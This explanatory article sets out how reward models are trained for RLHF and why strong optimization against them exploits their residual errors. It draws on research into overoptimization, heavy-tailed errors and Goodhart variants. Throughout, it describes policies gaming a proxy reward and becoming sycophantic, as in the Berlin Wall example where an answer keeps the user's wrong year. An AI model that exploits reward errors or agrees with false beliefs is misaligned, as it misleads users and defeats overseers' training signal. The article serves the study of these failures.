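# Do a reward model's remaining errors become what a strong optimizer exploits?

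## What is a reward model, and where do its remaining errors come from?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number scoring how good the answer is. Developers of language models build them because most of what they want from an answer (that it is helpful, clear, honest, suitably polite) is hard to write down as a rule that a program could check. But people can usually say which of two answers they prefer, and a network can learn to predict those choices. Developers then train the language model against these predictions instead of human judgements, which are slower and more expensive to collect. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

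The early recipe had three steps, following the pattern set by OpenAI's InstructGPT. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), OpenAI first trained the model on roughly 10,000 worked examples to teach it the question-and-answer format, then trained a reward model on comparisons for 33,000 prompts, and then optimized the model against that reward model on 31,000 prompts. Recipes have since gained many more stages, and for mathematics and code developers often replace the reward model with a program that checks the result. They still use reward models where no such check exists. The last stage of training for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, mixed checkable problems with general preference tuning against reward models.

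The language model being trained is called the policy because it defines a probability distribution over answers for each prompt. Before optimization, it is called the base policy. An evaluator is a person or model whose judgements train the reward model. The proxy reward is the score the reward model gives an answer. The true reward is how good the answer actually is by the standard the designers care about, and nobody observes it directly.

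### From choices to a score

An evaluator sees a prompt with two answers, A and B, and picks one. To turn many such picks into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Each answer has a score r, and the chance that an evaluator prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A one-point lead gives a 73% chance of winning, and a three-point lead gives 95%.

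Developers build the reward model by giving an existing language model a small extra layer that converts its final internal state into a single score. They then adjust the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing −log P(chosen answer preferred) over the data. The loss for a pair is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 if it scores one point lower, so training corrects misranked pairs most strongly.

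The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every answer's score changes no prediction, so a score of 4 is meaningless without the scores of other answers to the same prompt. The usual measure of a reward model's quality is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs that the model ranks the same way as the labels. It is an average over the pairs in the test set, and it counts any disagreement with a label as an error by the model.

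### From a score to a policy

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The language model does not change. A larger n means more optimization pressure, meaning a stronger preference for high-scoring answers.

Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights instead. The standard objective rewards a high average score and charges a penalty for drifting from the base policy:

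maximize (average proxy reward) − β × KL(policy ‖ base policy)

KL divergence, the quantity in the penalty, measures how far the optimized policy has drifted from the base policy. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the optimized policy to its probability under the base policy, averaged over the optimized policy's answers. It is measured in nats and is zero when the policy has not changed.

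If training solved this objective perfectly, the new probability of each answer would be its old probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. A one-point lead in score would then multiply an answer's odds against a rival by about 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 148 when β is 0.2. Real training only approximates this solution, but the formula shows that when the penalty is weak (small β), small differences in score almost entirely determine which answers the model favors.

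For best-of-n, the well-known expression for the divergence is log n − (n−1)/n. If the base policy's possible answers are ranked by score, a random answer has a rank u spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has the highest of n such ranks, so its probability density at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹ times that of a single draw. The divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio, which is log n plus (n−1) times the average of log u. For the highest of n ranks, log u averages −1/n, which gives the formula.

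In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) calculated the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the original policy as log n − (n − 1)/n. This gives 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000 answers and 10.0 for the best of 60,000, so sampling sixty times as many answers adds about four nats. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that the formula is an upper bound, not an exact value. Their counterexample is a policy with only two possible answers, each with probability one half. Its divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n is, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to the true value when each answer is so improbable that n draws almost never repeat one, which is roughly true of long free-form text but not of yes-or-no replies. Gao and colleagues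 also caution against using KL divergence to compare methods, because reinforcement learning produced a much larger divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimization.

### Two sources of residual error

Residual error is the proxy reward minus the true reward. (The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), by Wang, Tian and colleagues, defines the gap with the opposite sign.) As with scores, only differences in error between answers to the same prompt matter, so a reward model that overrates every answer by two points does no harm.

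It helps to imagine a third quantity, the score that would result from unlimited comparisons by the same evaluators and a network large enough to fit them perfectly. Call it the labels' reward. Then

proxy − true = (proxy − labels' reward) + (labels' reward − true)

The first bracket is the reward model's failure to reproduce the labels, which comes from having too few comparisons or too small a network. Gao and colleagues isolated this error by replacing human evaluators with a large fixed reward model. Its score, the gold reward, counted as the truth and supplied every label, so the labels could not be wrong by that standard. Their reward models did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and all of them improved with more data beyond that.

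More data improves the reward model slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and measured the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach with each reward model. This peak rose linearly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. As the data increased five-hundredfold, the square root of log M rose only from 2.5 to 3.6. The same curve fitted almost as well with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones. Random mistakes by evaluators therefore belong with this first kind of error, because they slow learning but more data reduces their effect.

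Reward models trained on human choices also fail in this way. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models on pairs of answers built to isolate one superficial feature at a time. The models disagreed with the majority of human judges in 39.4% of evaluations, though the pairs were chosen to be difficult for the models, so this figure is not their ordinary error rate. The features correlated positively with the models' preferences (0.36) and slightly negatively with people's (−0.12), which suggests that the models had learned a shortcut that the judges did not use.

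The second bracket is the labels' failure to match the truth. Evaluators work under instructions and time pressure, and as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, they may choose an answer because it is longer, or reward confidence when the answer is wrong. Whether this matters in the end depends on direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, separate influences that are independent and centred on a stable judgement, which average out over many labels, from those that persistently push the same way, which do not. (Their own candidate for the second kind, stress among annotators, is a hypothesis they have yet to test. The statistical distinction holds regardless.)

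Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) prove a sharper version in *BA-DPO*. Suppose each evaluator adds a personal bonus to any answer with some attribute, such as a signature with a certain kind of name. If the true reward of all such answers rose by half a point and every evaluator's bonus fell by half a point, every choice probability would stay the same. The votes can therefore show how evaluators' biases differ, but not their average bias, and more votes from the same pool would not change that. The same algebra applies to other attributes, such as agreeing with the user. They also ran an experiment with simulated evaluators who favoured certain signatures. They trained a policy with direct preference optimization, which fits the policy to the choices without a separate reward model. The policy began with an even split and ended up giving the favoured kind a probability of 0.96.

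More comparisons from the same evaluators and a larger network both reduce the first kind of error, but neither corrects the errors that the evaluators share. Correcting those requires evaluators with different biases, answers checked against facts, or an outside assumption about how large the bias is.

### Errors that follow belief

Suppose a user writes, "I'm preparing a talk on the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1987. What led up to it?" One answer gives a fluent account that keeps the wrong year. Another says that the Wall fell in 1989 and then gives the same account. An evaluator who also vaguely remembers the year as 1987 will probably pick the first answer. An evaluator who knows the right year may pick it too, if they find the correction a little rude.

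If enough evaluators choose that way, the reward model acquires belief-correlated error, which is residual error that raises the score of answers agreeing with what the user or evaluator already believes, whether or not that belief is true. A model trained on this reward may then become sycophantic, meaning that it endorses a user's stated or implied belief when the belief is false or unsound. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) count only agreement with a false belief that the prompt signals, so a model that gets the year wrong with no hint from the user has made an ordinary mistake.

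This kind of error is easy to miss because a bonus for agreement favours the right answer whenever the user's belief is true, and most of what people say in passing about dates and places is true. A test set with few false beliefs will barely reveal it. The error also need not come from the evaluators. A small network might learn that agreement is good from the many prompts where it is, and fail to learn the exceptions even where the labels mark them correctly. More data could fix the error in that case.

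### The argument in four premises

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For a reward model, the law predicts that proxy reward will track true reward less well once a policy is trained to increase the proxy. Researchers distinguish four variants of the law by why the measure gets worse.

The argument about sycophancy is a special case, and it runs as follows.

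1. However accurate a reward model is on average, some residual error remains.
2. Optimization favours answers with high proxy reward.
3. Answers with high proxy reward are, on average, more overrated than ordinary answers.
4. If the errors follow what users or evaluators believe, the policy learns to agree with them.

The conclusion is that accuracy on average offers little protection, because a strong optimizer does not sample answers on average.

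Few people dispute that some error remains when a reward model is trained to predict human preference. Wang and colleagues attribute it to trying to represent many values with one number. Optimization favours high scores by construction, although designers choose how strongly. The disagreement is about whether the answers it favours tend to be overrated. Gao and colleagues show that they are, but fairly harmlessly, if the error is independent, normally distributed noise and the true reward is also normally distributed. In that case, true reward keeps rising with proxy reward but falls short of it. For optimization to make the policy worse, the errors must follow some other pattern, and how often they do is an empirical question.

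The step from belief-correlated error to a sycophantic policy is the most disputed. Shapira and colleagues derive it only for prompts where agreeing answers score higher than correcting ones, a gap they call reward tilt, and on many prompts the correcting answers score higher. The evidence from trained models is also mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's preference data in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of what people chose, but it also cites conflicting reports on whether models are already sycophantic before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested three open models at every major training checkpoint on three benchmarks. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, which raised it in only 4 of 9 cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points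 in those cases.

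## Why does picking the highest-scoring answer also pick out the reward model's errors?

If two answers to the same prompt are equally good, the reward model will still score them slightly differently because it makes a different error on each, and best-of-n sampling will keep the one with the more favorable error. A slightly worse answer can also be selected if the reward model overrates it by enough. The selected answer's error therefore tends to be positive even when the errors average zero over all the answers.

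The size of this effect depends on the distribution of the errors. Write the proxy reward r as the true reward v plus the residual error e:

r = v + e

Let v and e both average zero over the base policy's answers. In the simplest case v and e are independent and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). The average true reward of answers with a given score is then

E[v | r] = r × Var(v) / (Var(v) + Var(e))

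and the rest of the score is error. If error makes up a fifth of the variance of the scores, it makes up a fifth of every high score, on average. Gao and colleagues prove this identity, along with an approximate version for errors of any distribution that stay within a narrow band.

### A worked example

Suppose the true reward has variance 1 and the error has variance 0.25. The correlation ρ between score and true reward is then 1/√1.25, or 0.894. For two random answers, the difference in score and the difference in true reward have the same correlation. Two normal variables with mean zero and correlation ρ share a sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, so the reward model gives the better answer the higher score about 85% of the time.

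The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The scores have a standard deviation of 1.118, so the winning answer scores 3.62 on average. Four fifths of that, 2.90, is true reward, and 0.72 is error. The errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, so an error of 0.72 is larger than about 93% of them. With a perfect reward model, the winning answer would have an average true reward of 3.24.

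Cutting the error variance to 0.0625 raises accuracy to about 92%, and the table compares the two reward models.

| Answers sampled | Score (85% accurate) | True reward | Error | Score (92% accurate) | True reward | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 | 1.59 | 1.49 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 | 2.58 | 2.43 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 | 3.34 | 3.14 | 0.20 |

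The reward model's errors concentrate in the highest-scoring answer, and more so as the number of candidates, n, grows. But that answer's true reward also grows, and a more accurate reward model gives both a better answer and a smaller error. This does not support the claim that average accuracy offers little protection.

This still holds when the error depends on the true reward, as long as the two are jointly normal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) works out that case. If a is the variance of the true reward, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, the true reward of high-scoring answers grows as (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) times the score. The paper assumes that a is larger than b, which makes the factor positive. Without that assumption, the factor can be negative, but only if score and true reward are negatively correlated, and such a reward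 model would rank fewer than half of all pairs correctly. So under joint normality, optimizing harder against any reward model that ranks more than half of all pairs correctly keeps increasing the true reward. The argument that a strong optimizer ends up worse off needs a further assumption about the errors.

### When very large errors are not very rare

One candidate for that premise is a heavy tail. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the standard definition, under which a distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than exp(−tx) as x grows, for every positive t. The normal distribution is light-tailed, with a probability below 10⁻²³ of landing more than ten standard deviations above the mean. The Pareto, log-normal and Student's t distributions are heavy-tailed.

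Kwa and colleagues prove that if the base policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence from the base policy arbitrarily close to zero. Their construction raises the total probability of all answers scoring above a high threshold t to roughly 1/t. Each of those answers scores more than t, so together they add at least about one point to the average. The KL divergence is roughly 1/t times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability increased. For a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence approaches zero as t rises.

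Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. Raising the probability of scores above 100 from one in a million to 1% lifts the average by about 1.5 points and takes 0.08 nats of KL divergence from the original distribution. Raising the probability of scores above 10,000 to 0.01% lifts the average by the same amount and takes less than 0.002 nats. If scores were instead normally distributed with variance 1, raising the probability of scores above 100 to 1% would take about 50 nats. The smallest divergence that gains one point would then be 0.5 nats, from shifting the whole distribution upwards, which favours every better-scoring answer a little.

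Kwa and colleagues also prove that the average of a light-tailed quantity must return to its base level as KL divergence goes to zero, so a light-tailed true reward barely changes under the heavy-tailed construction. When the errors make the scores heavy-tailed, the policy gives the base policy's answers almost all the time and, very rarely, an answer with an enormous score. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, though in this result the model ends up about as good as the base policy.

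The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty the score and the divergence would more likely both keep growing, so the true reward could grow too. They worry more about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target, because a toy model leads them to expect that true reward would end up near its base level. A reward with a hard upper limit prevents the problem. A language model with a limited answer length can give only finitely many answers, so its scores cannot strictly be heavy-tailed, but the problem can still arise in practice if a heavy-tailed distribution describes them well up to very large values.

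If the errors have light tails and are independent of true reward, the policy gains exactly as much true reward as it would from a perfect reward model with the same β. The ideal policy's factor of exp(r/β) splits into exp(v/β) × exp(e/β), where v is true reward and e is error, and independence means the second factor has no effect on the distribution of v. The errors only add to the divergence. In the worked example with β = 1, true reward rises by 1 and error by 0.25, and the divergence is 0.625 nats, compared with 0.5 for a perfect reward model. If the error is heavy-tailed, the average of exp(e/β) is infinite, so no best policy exists for any β.

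Kwa and colleagues prove that in the light-tailed case true reward grows without limit as β goes to zero, provided it has no upper bound. They state this for light tails generally, but an error with an exponential tail is an exception, because the average of exp(e/β) becomes infinite once β falls to the scale of the tail. They find the same split between heavy and light tails for a cruder optimizer that keeps any answer scoring above a threshold. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from the same additive model. In that model, normally distributed errors do little damage, but errors with a thicker power-law tail than the true reward make score and true reward negatively correlated among the top scores.

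*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) covers the intermediate cases for best-of-n, assuming that the true reward is bounded and the error independent. The result depends on how much less likely an error becomes with each extra point. If each extra point reduces the likelihood by a larger factor than the last, a very high score is strong evidence of a good answer. If an extra point barely reduces the likelihood, a very high score is almost no evidence.

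| Error distribution | Price of one more point of error | Winner's average true reward as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Keeps rising | Rises towards the maximum |
| Laplace (exponential tails) | Constant | Rises to a plateau below the maximum |
| Student's t | Falls towards zero | Eventually returns to that of a random answer |

For example, if true reward is spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73 and a Laplace error has variance 0.25, the plateau is at 1.38.

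A heavy tail can also be too mild to matter. In simulations with up to 512 answers, Gui and colleagues found that true reward rose and then fell when the errors followed a Student's t distribution with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom (fewer degrees mean a heavier tail). With 30 degrees of freedom, true reward rose throughout, because its eventual fall back to average was too slow to show in that range.

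### What independence leaves out

Kwa and colleagues' reassuring results assume that a reward model's error on an answer is independent of how good the answer is. Their alarming result about KL divergence doesn't need this assumption, and they say that real reward models seem to violate it. A reward model would violate it by scoring bad answers more erratically than good ones, or by giving a bonus for a trait common among bad answers.

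Their counterexample shows how little it takes. Let true reward be normal with variance 1. Let the error be zero for answers with a true reward below −1 or above 1, and normal with variance 4 for the mediocre answers in between. The errors average zero at every level of quality, and none of them has a heavy tail. But an answer can score above 4 in only two ways, by being worth more than 4 or by being mediocre with a large error, and the second is more than 500 times as common. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of the selected answers approaches 1, the upper edge of the mediocre band, whereas independent light-tailed errors would have let it grow without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as zero, but the better mediocre answers need smaller errors to clear the threshold, so they come to dominate.)

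Gui and colleagues prove a related result for a bounded true reward. If the reward model's errors are normal but their variance depends on the true reward, best-of-n converges on answers at the level of true reward where the errors vary most. If those are the worst answers, best-of-n with enough samples does worse than picking at random. They simulated six cases in which worse answers had noisier scores, and in four of them the true reward of the selected answer clearly rose and then fell. In the case with the largest fall, the selected answer ended up worse than a random one. In one of the failing cases, the reward model still had a rank accuracy of 0.828, close to the 85% in the harmless example above.

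There is some evidence that real reward models behave like this. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, used 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with an answering model, covering school and competition mathematics, formal proofs and programming contests. They scored the answers with six leading reward models. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers often had a larger variance. If both sets of scores are normal, the best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one at about

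n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average with a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.25, n* is about 3,000. At 1.3 it is about 260. So a small difference in spread, which would hardly change pairwise accuracy, can decide whether a thousand samples help or hurt.

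The result is even worse when the errors depend on the true reward and also have a heavy tail. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the answers with the lowest true reward get the largest errors, and the average true reward of the selected answers falls to its minimum. In their example it falls faster when the tail is lighter, so the weight of the tail alone does not determine how bad the result is.

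Errors that follow what an evaluator believes are another kind of dependence, and they need separate treatment because the evaluators may share them.

### What the tails of real reward models look like

Nobody observes the true reward, so Kwa and colleagues measured the tail of the scores. They reasoned that if the scores are light-tailed, the errors almost certainly are too, although in unusual cases a heavy-tailed true reward and heavy-tailed errors can cancel. They tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the Pythia model's scores looked roughly normal and Starling's were ambiguous, with one outlier. On 16,000 short texts written by the chat model Llama 7B, Starling's scores looked roughly normal.

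Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best sequence it found was so improbable under Llama that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence from Llama and raise the average score by only about 0.02. Favouring better-scoring ordinary answers would raise the score far more for the same divergence. They concluded that the reward models were consistent with light tails, but noted that they had searched only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

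Another limitation of these tests is that the texts from Llama started from five random tokens, so the measurement pooled many unrelated texts, whereas best-of-n chooses among answers to one prompt. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) draws the same distinction between a population of queries and the tail for a single prompt. It also shows that the standard error of the usual tail estimate is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of extreme observations when the tail is close to exponential. The top 1% of 16,000 texts is 160 observations, which gives a standard error of about 0.08. A sample of that size could not reliably distinguish a normal distribution, which has a tail parameter of zero, from a Student's t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, which has a tail parameter of 0.1.

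Estimating the tail separately for each prompt is harder because each prompt has fewer answers. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) does this using each prompt's highest-scoring answers. Using only a few of them makes the estimate noisy, but using many includes the middle of the distribution, where the tail formula does not hold.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also reports that widely used open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on prompts like those they were trained on. Its experiments had to add heavy tails artificially to study them. Heavy tails could still appear, it notes, with unfamiliar prompts or occasional freak answers.

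Gui and colleagues checked more directly whether high-scoring answers were correct. They used public data with 32 answers per prompt from four base policies, covering five kinds of task with checkable answers. They tested 13 learned reward models on each kind of task, for 65 combinations. In six of these, all in code generation, the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than average.

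Only one combination met their test for a rise followed by a fall. Eurus-RM-7B did best at n = 2 and had lost 5.9 percentage points of correctness by n = 32. Three other reward models lowered correctness from the first extra sample. One of them, Starling-7B, lost 16.5 points, and it has the same name and size as the model Kwa and colleagues tested. If it is the same model, a reward model whose scores look normal on general text can still favour wrong programs.

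Gui and colleagues tried to predict when limiting n would help on held-out data, which happened in only 9 of 130 cases. The spread of the top scores predicted these cases worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.355 (AUC is the probability that a predictor ranks a real case above a false one, so guessing gives 0.5). The correctness of the top-scoring answers had an AUC of 0.983, and ordinary rank accuracy had one of 0.972. So on these tasks the less accurate reward models were usually the exploitable ones, which fits the simple normal model better than the alarming one. But choosing among 32 answers is light optimization pressure. Gui and colleagues also prove that a fault confined to the top fraction δ of the scores hardly affects best-of-n until n approaches 1/δ, so a fault in the top thousandth would hardly show at n = 32.

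The same arithmetic limits what pairwise accuracy can detect. At n = 64, the winner has about a 50% chance of coming from the top 1% of the base policy's answers. Only about 2% of random pairs include such an answer, so a reward model could get all of those pairs wrong and lose only about two percentage points of accuracy.

### Where this leaves Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing a measure can break its link with the goal.

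The worked example shows regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its noise. Manheim and Garrabrant regard it as unavoidable. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest variant to beat, because Bayesian reasoning corrects for it. In the example, multiplying every score by 0.8 corrects the estimate of the winner's true reward but leaves the same answer in first place. The correction would change the choice only if the developer knew that the reward model was noisier on some answers than on others. An independent heavy-tailed error is also regressional, since it is noise that gets selected along with quality. Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model assumes normal noise, but with heavier-tailed noise even this variant can eliminate the whole benefit of optimization.

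Causal Goodhart arises when a measure is correlated with the goal, but the things that raise the measure don't produce the goal. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers may be better because they are more informative, and a reward model may learn to reward length itself. A policy trained on that reward model then writes longer answers that are no more informative. A reward model could learn to reward agreeing with the user in the same way.

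In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with its own goals manipulates the measure. Gao and colleagues thought in 2022 that their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not hold for models that could.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches answers unlike those on which people observed the link between measure and goal. The measure may be a simplification that works only within the observed range, or the relationship itself may change outside it. Length can fail this way too, if longer answers were better throughout the training data but stop being better beyond some point. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate because the change can be sudden.

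Normal, independent noise doesn't explain why the gold reward eventually fell as the proxy reward rose in Gao and colleagues' experiments. They expect extremal Goodhart to be the main cause. Kwa and colleagues found light tails in open reward models, so they suggest that the errors depend on the true reward, and that answers with large errors also tend to be bad. The two explanations are compatible, because answers far from the training data could be both worse and more overrated. Kwa and colleagues also leave open the possibility that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors and the open ones do not.

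## What have experiments found when models are optimized hard against a reward model?

Theory leaves open whether hard optimization makes a policy worse, because that depends on how the reward model's errors relate to the true reward. Testing this requires grading every answer, and human grades are too expensive to collect at that scale. Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model in place of human graders, which let them track the "true" reward throughout optimization. Several later experiments use the same design.

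### A stand-in for the truth

Gao and colleagues took their prompts and models from InstructGPT. The policy in most of their experiments was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, already trained on human demonstrations. The gold model was InstructGPT's reward model, with 6 billion parameters. They used it to score 100,000 pairs of the policy's answers and always labeled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They kept a tenth of these synthetic comparisons for testing and used the rest to train reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

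They optimized against these reward models using best-of-n sampling, with up to 60,000 answers per prompt, and reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that changes the model in small steps, without a KL penalty except when studying the penalty itself. They shifted all scores so that the base policy averages zero and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one.

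With both methods, the proxy reward kept climbing, while the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. This pattern holds for averages over many prompts and can be hard to see in any single one. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the highest-scoring of 10 answers under a small reward model was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The highest-scoring of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34), and the highest-scoring of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes (proxy 0.95, gold 0.55).

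### The two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. They found that a different formula fitted each method:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. (This β is different from the one that weights the KL penalty in the standard training objective.) In both formulas, α sets how much gold reward the policy gains per unit of distance early on, and β sets how quickly that gain shrinks as the policy moves further away.

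Under these formulas, the gold reward for best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and falls back to the base policy's level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls back to the base policy's level at e times that distance, or about 2.7 times. Since KL divergence is d², a policy loses its whole gain at 4 times the peak's KL divergence with best-of-n and at about 7.4 times with reinforcement learning.

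The best-of-n formula has stronger support than the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose it when they had data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They had no such advance test for the reinforcement learning formula, and it cannot be right very close to the base policy, because its slope there is infinite. They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which is the only one of the two reward curves that a developer normally sees.

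The divergence is measured by its square root, d, because the winning answer's score rises almost in a straight line with d. In the earlier worked example with normal, independent errors, the score divided by d is 1.45 at n = 10, 1.47 at n = 100 and 1.49 at n = 1,000. The winner's true reward also rises almost in a straight line, with a slope of about 1.2. Errors of this kind lower the slope by a fraction equal to the share of the variance that is error, but they never bend the line downwards.

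Gao and colleagues attribute the difference between the slope of the proxy reward and α to regressional Goodhart, and β mostly to extremal Goodhart. This interpretation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

### What moves the peak

Reward model size had the clearest effect. For best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, one α fitted reward models of every size, while β fell as the reward model grew.

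A small fall in β matters a lot under the reinforcement learning formula. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, values chosen for illustration, the gold reward peaks at 1.36 after 7.4 nats. If β falls by a fifth to 0.4, the peak rises to 1.79 and comes at 20 nats. So a larger reward model gives a better policy and allows much more optimization before the gold reward starts to fall. But as long as β is above zero, the gold reward will eventually fall if the policy moves far enough.

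More comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, though α and β did not change in a regular way with the amount of data. Reward models did little better than guessing until they had more than about 2,000 comparisons. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693 (the logarithm of 2), and one pass through 2,000 comparisons lowered it only to 0.686. Four passes through the same 2,000 gave 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655, so extra training steps barely helped without more distinct examples. Larger reward models needed nearly as many comparisons to pass this threshold. Gao and colleagues say this contradicts some of their other internal findings and may be a quirk of the set-up.

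They also guessed that two reward models with the same validation loss (the loss on held-out comparisons) would hold up equally well under optimization, whether the loss came from a bigger network or from more data. They found what they call weak evidence for this in the gold reward at n = 1,000. If it were generally true, a developer could use held-out comparisons alone to judge how hard to optimize, but later work on whether accuracy predicts the outcome gives reason to doubt it.

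"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that policy size mattered less than expected. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, but the gold reward of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. The more capable policy was no better at finding the reward model's errors, though the comparison covered only two sizes.

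Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n, but Gao and colleagues found the two much more similar when compared at equal proxy reward. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward but eventually reached a higher peak gold reward.

The widely used KL penalty raised the proxy reward a policy reached at a given KL divergence, but left its gold reward at that divergence unchanged. The penalty only made the policy stop moving sooner, so its effect on gold reward was like that of ending training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. By their formula, gathering fresh labels between rounds of training should do more than the penalty, because it raises the final gold reward.

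### The same curve without a separate reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that direct preference optimization (DPO) produces the same curve. One explanation of the fall in reinforcement learning is that the policy keeps producing new answers, and the reward model has to score some that are unlike those it learned from. That can't explain the fall in DPO, which fits the policy to a fixed set of comparisons.

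DPO still has a reward model in a sense. The ideal solution of the standard objective multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/β), where β is again the weight on the KL penalty. A policy therefore implies a score for every answer, equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. DPO adjusts the policy until these implied scores predict the recorded choices.

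Rafailov and colleagues trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They used seven values of β and three loss functions, DPO and the related IPO and SLiC. GPT-4 then compared each model's summaries with the dataset's summaries for 256 held-out posts. With every loss function, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Models with a weak penalty (low β) often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse.

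The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a curve quadratic in KL divergence. A curve quadratic in d, like the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data therefore support the rise and fall, and the use of d on the horizontal axis, more than they support one formula over the other.

Model size had a strong effect here. At the same β, the smallest model moved much further from its starting point and its performance began to decline almost at once, while the largest was less prone to overoptimization. Gao and colleagues found no such effect of policy size, but the results need not conflict. In DPO a single network is both the policy and the implied reward model, and they did find that larger reward models are harder to exploit.

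The choice of loss also affected overoptimization. The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers widens, so training always pushes the gap wider. IPO sets a fixed target for the gap and penalizes overshooting it. IPO was less prone to overoptimization, and the largest model trained with it showed little or none.

DPO is known to lengthen answers, so Rafailov and colleagues also tried a version that corrects for length. The correction changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence. The win rate still rose and then fell, and the decline may have been worse, so length was not the only thing being exploited.

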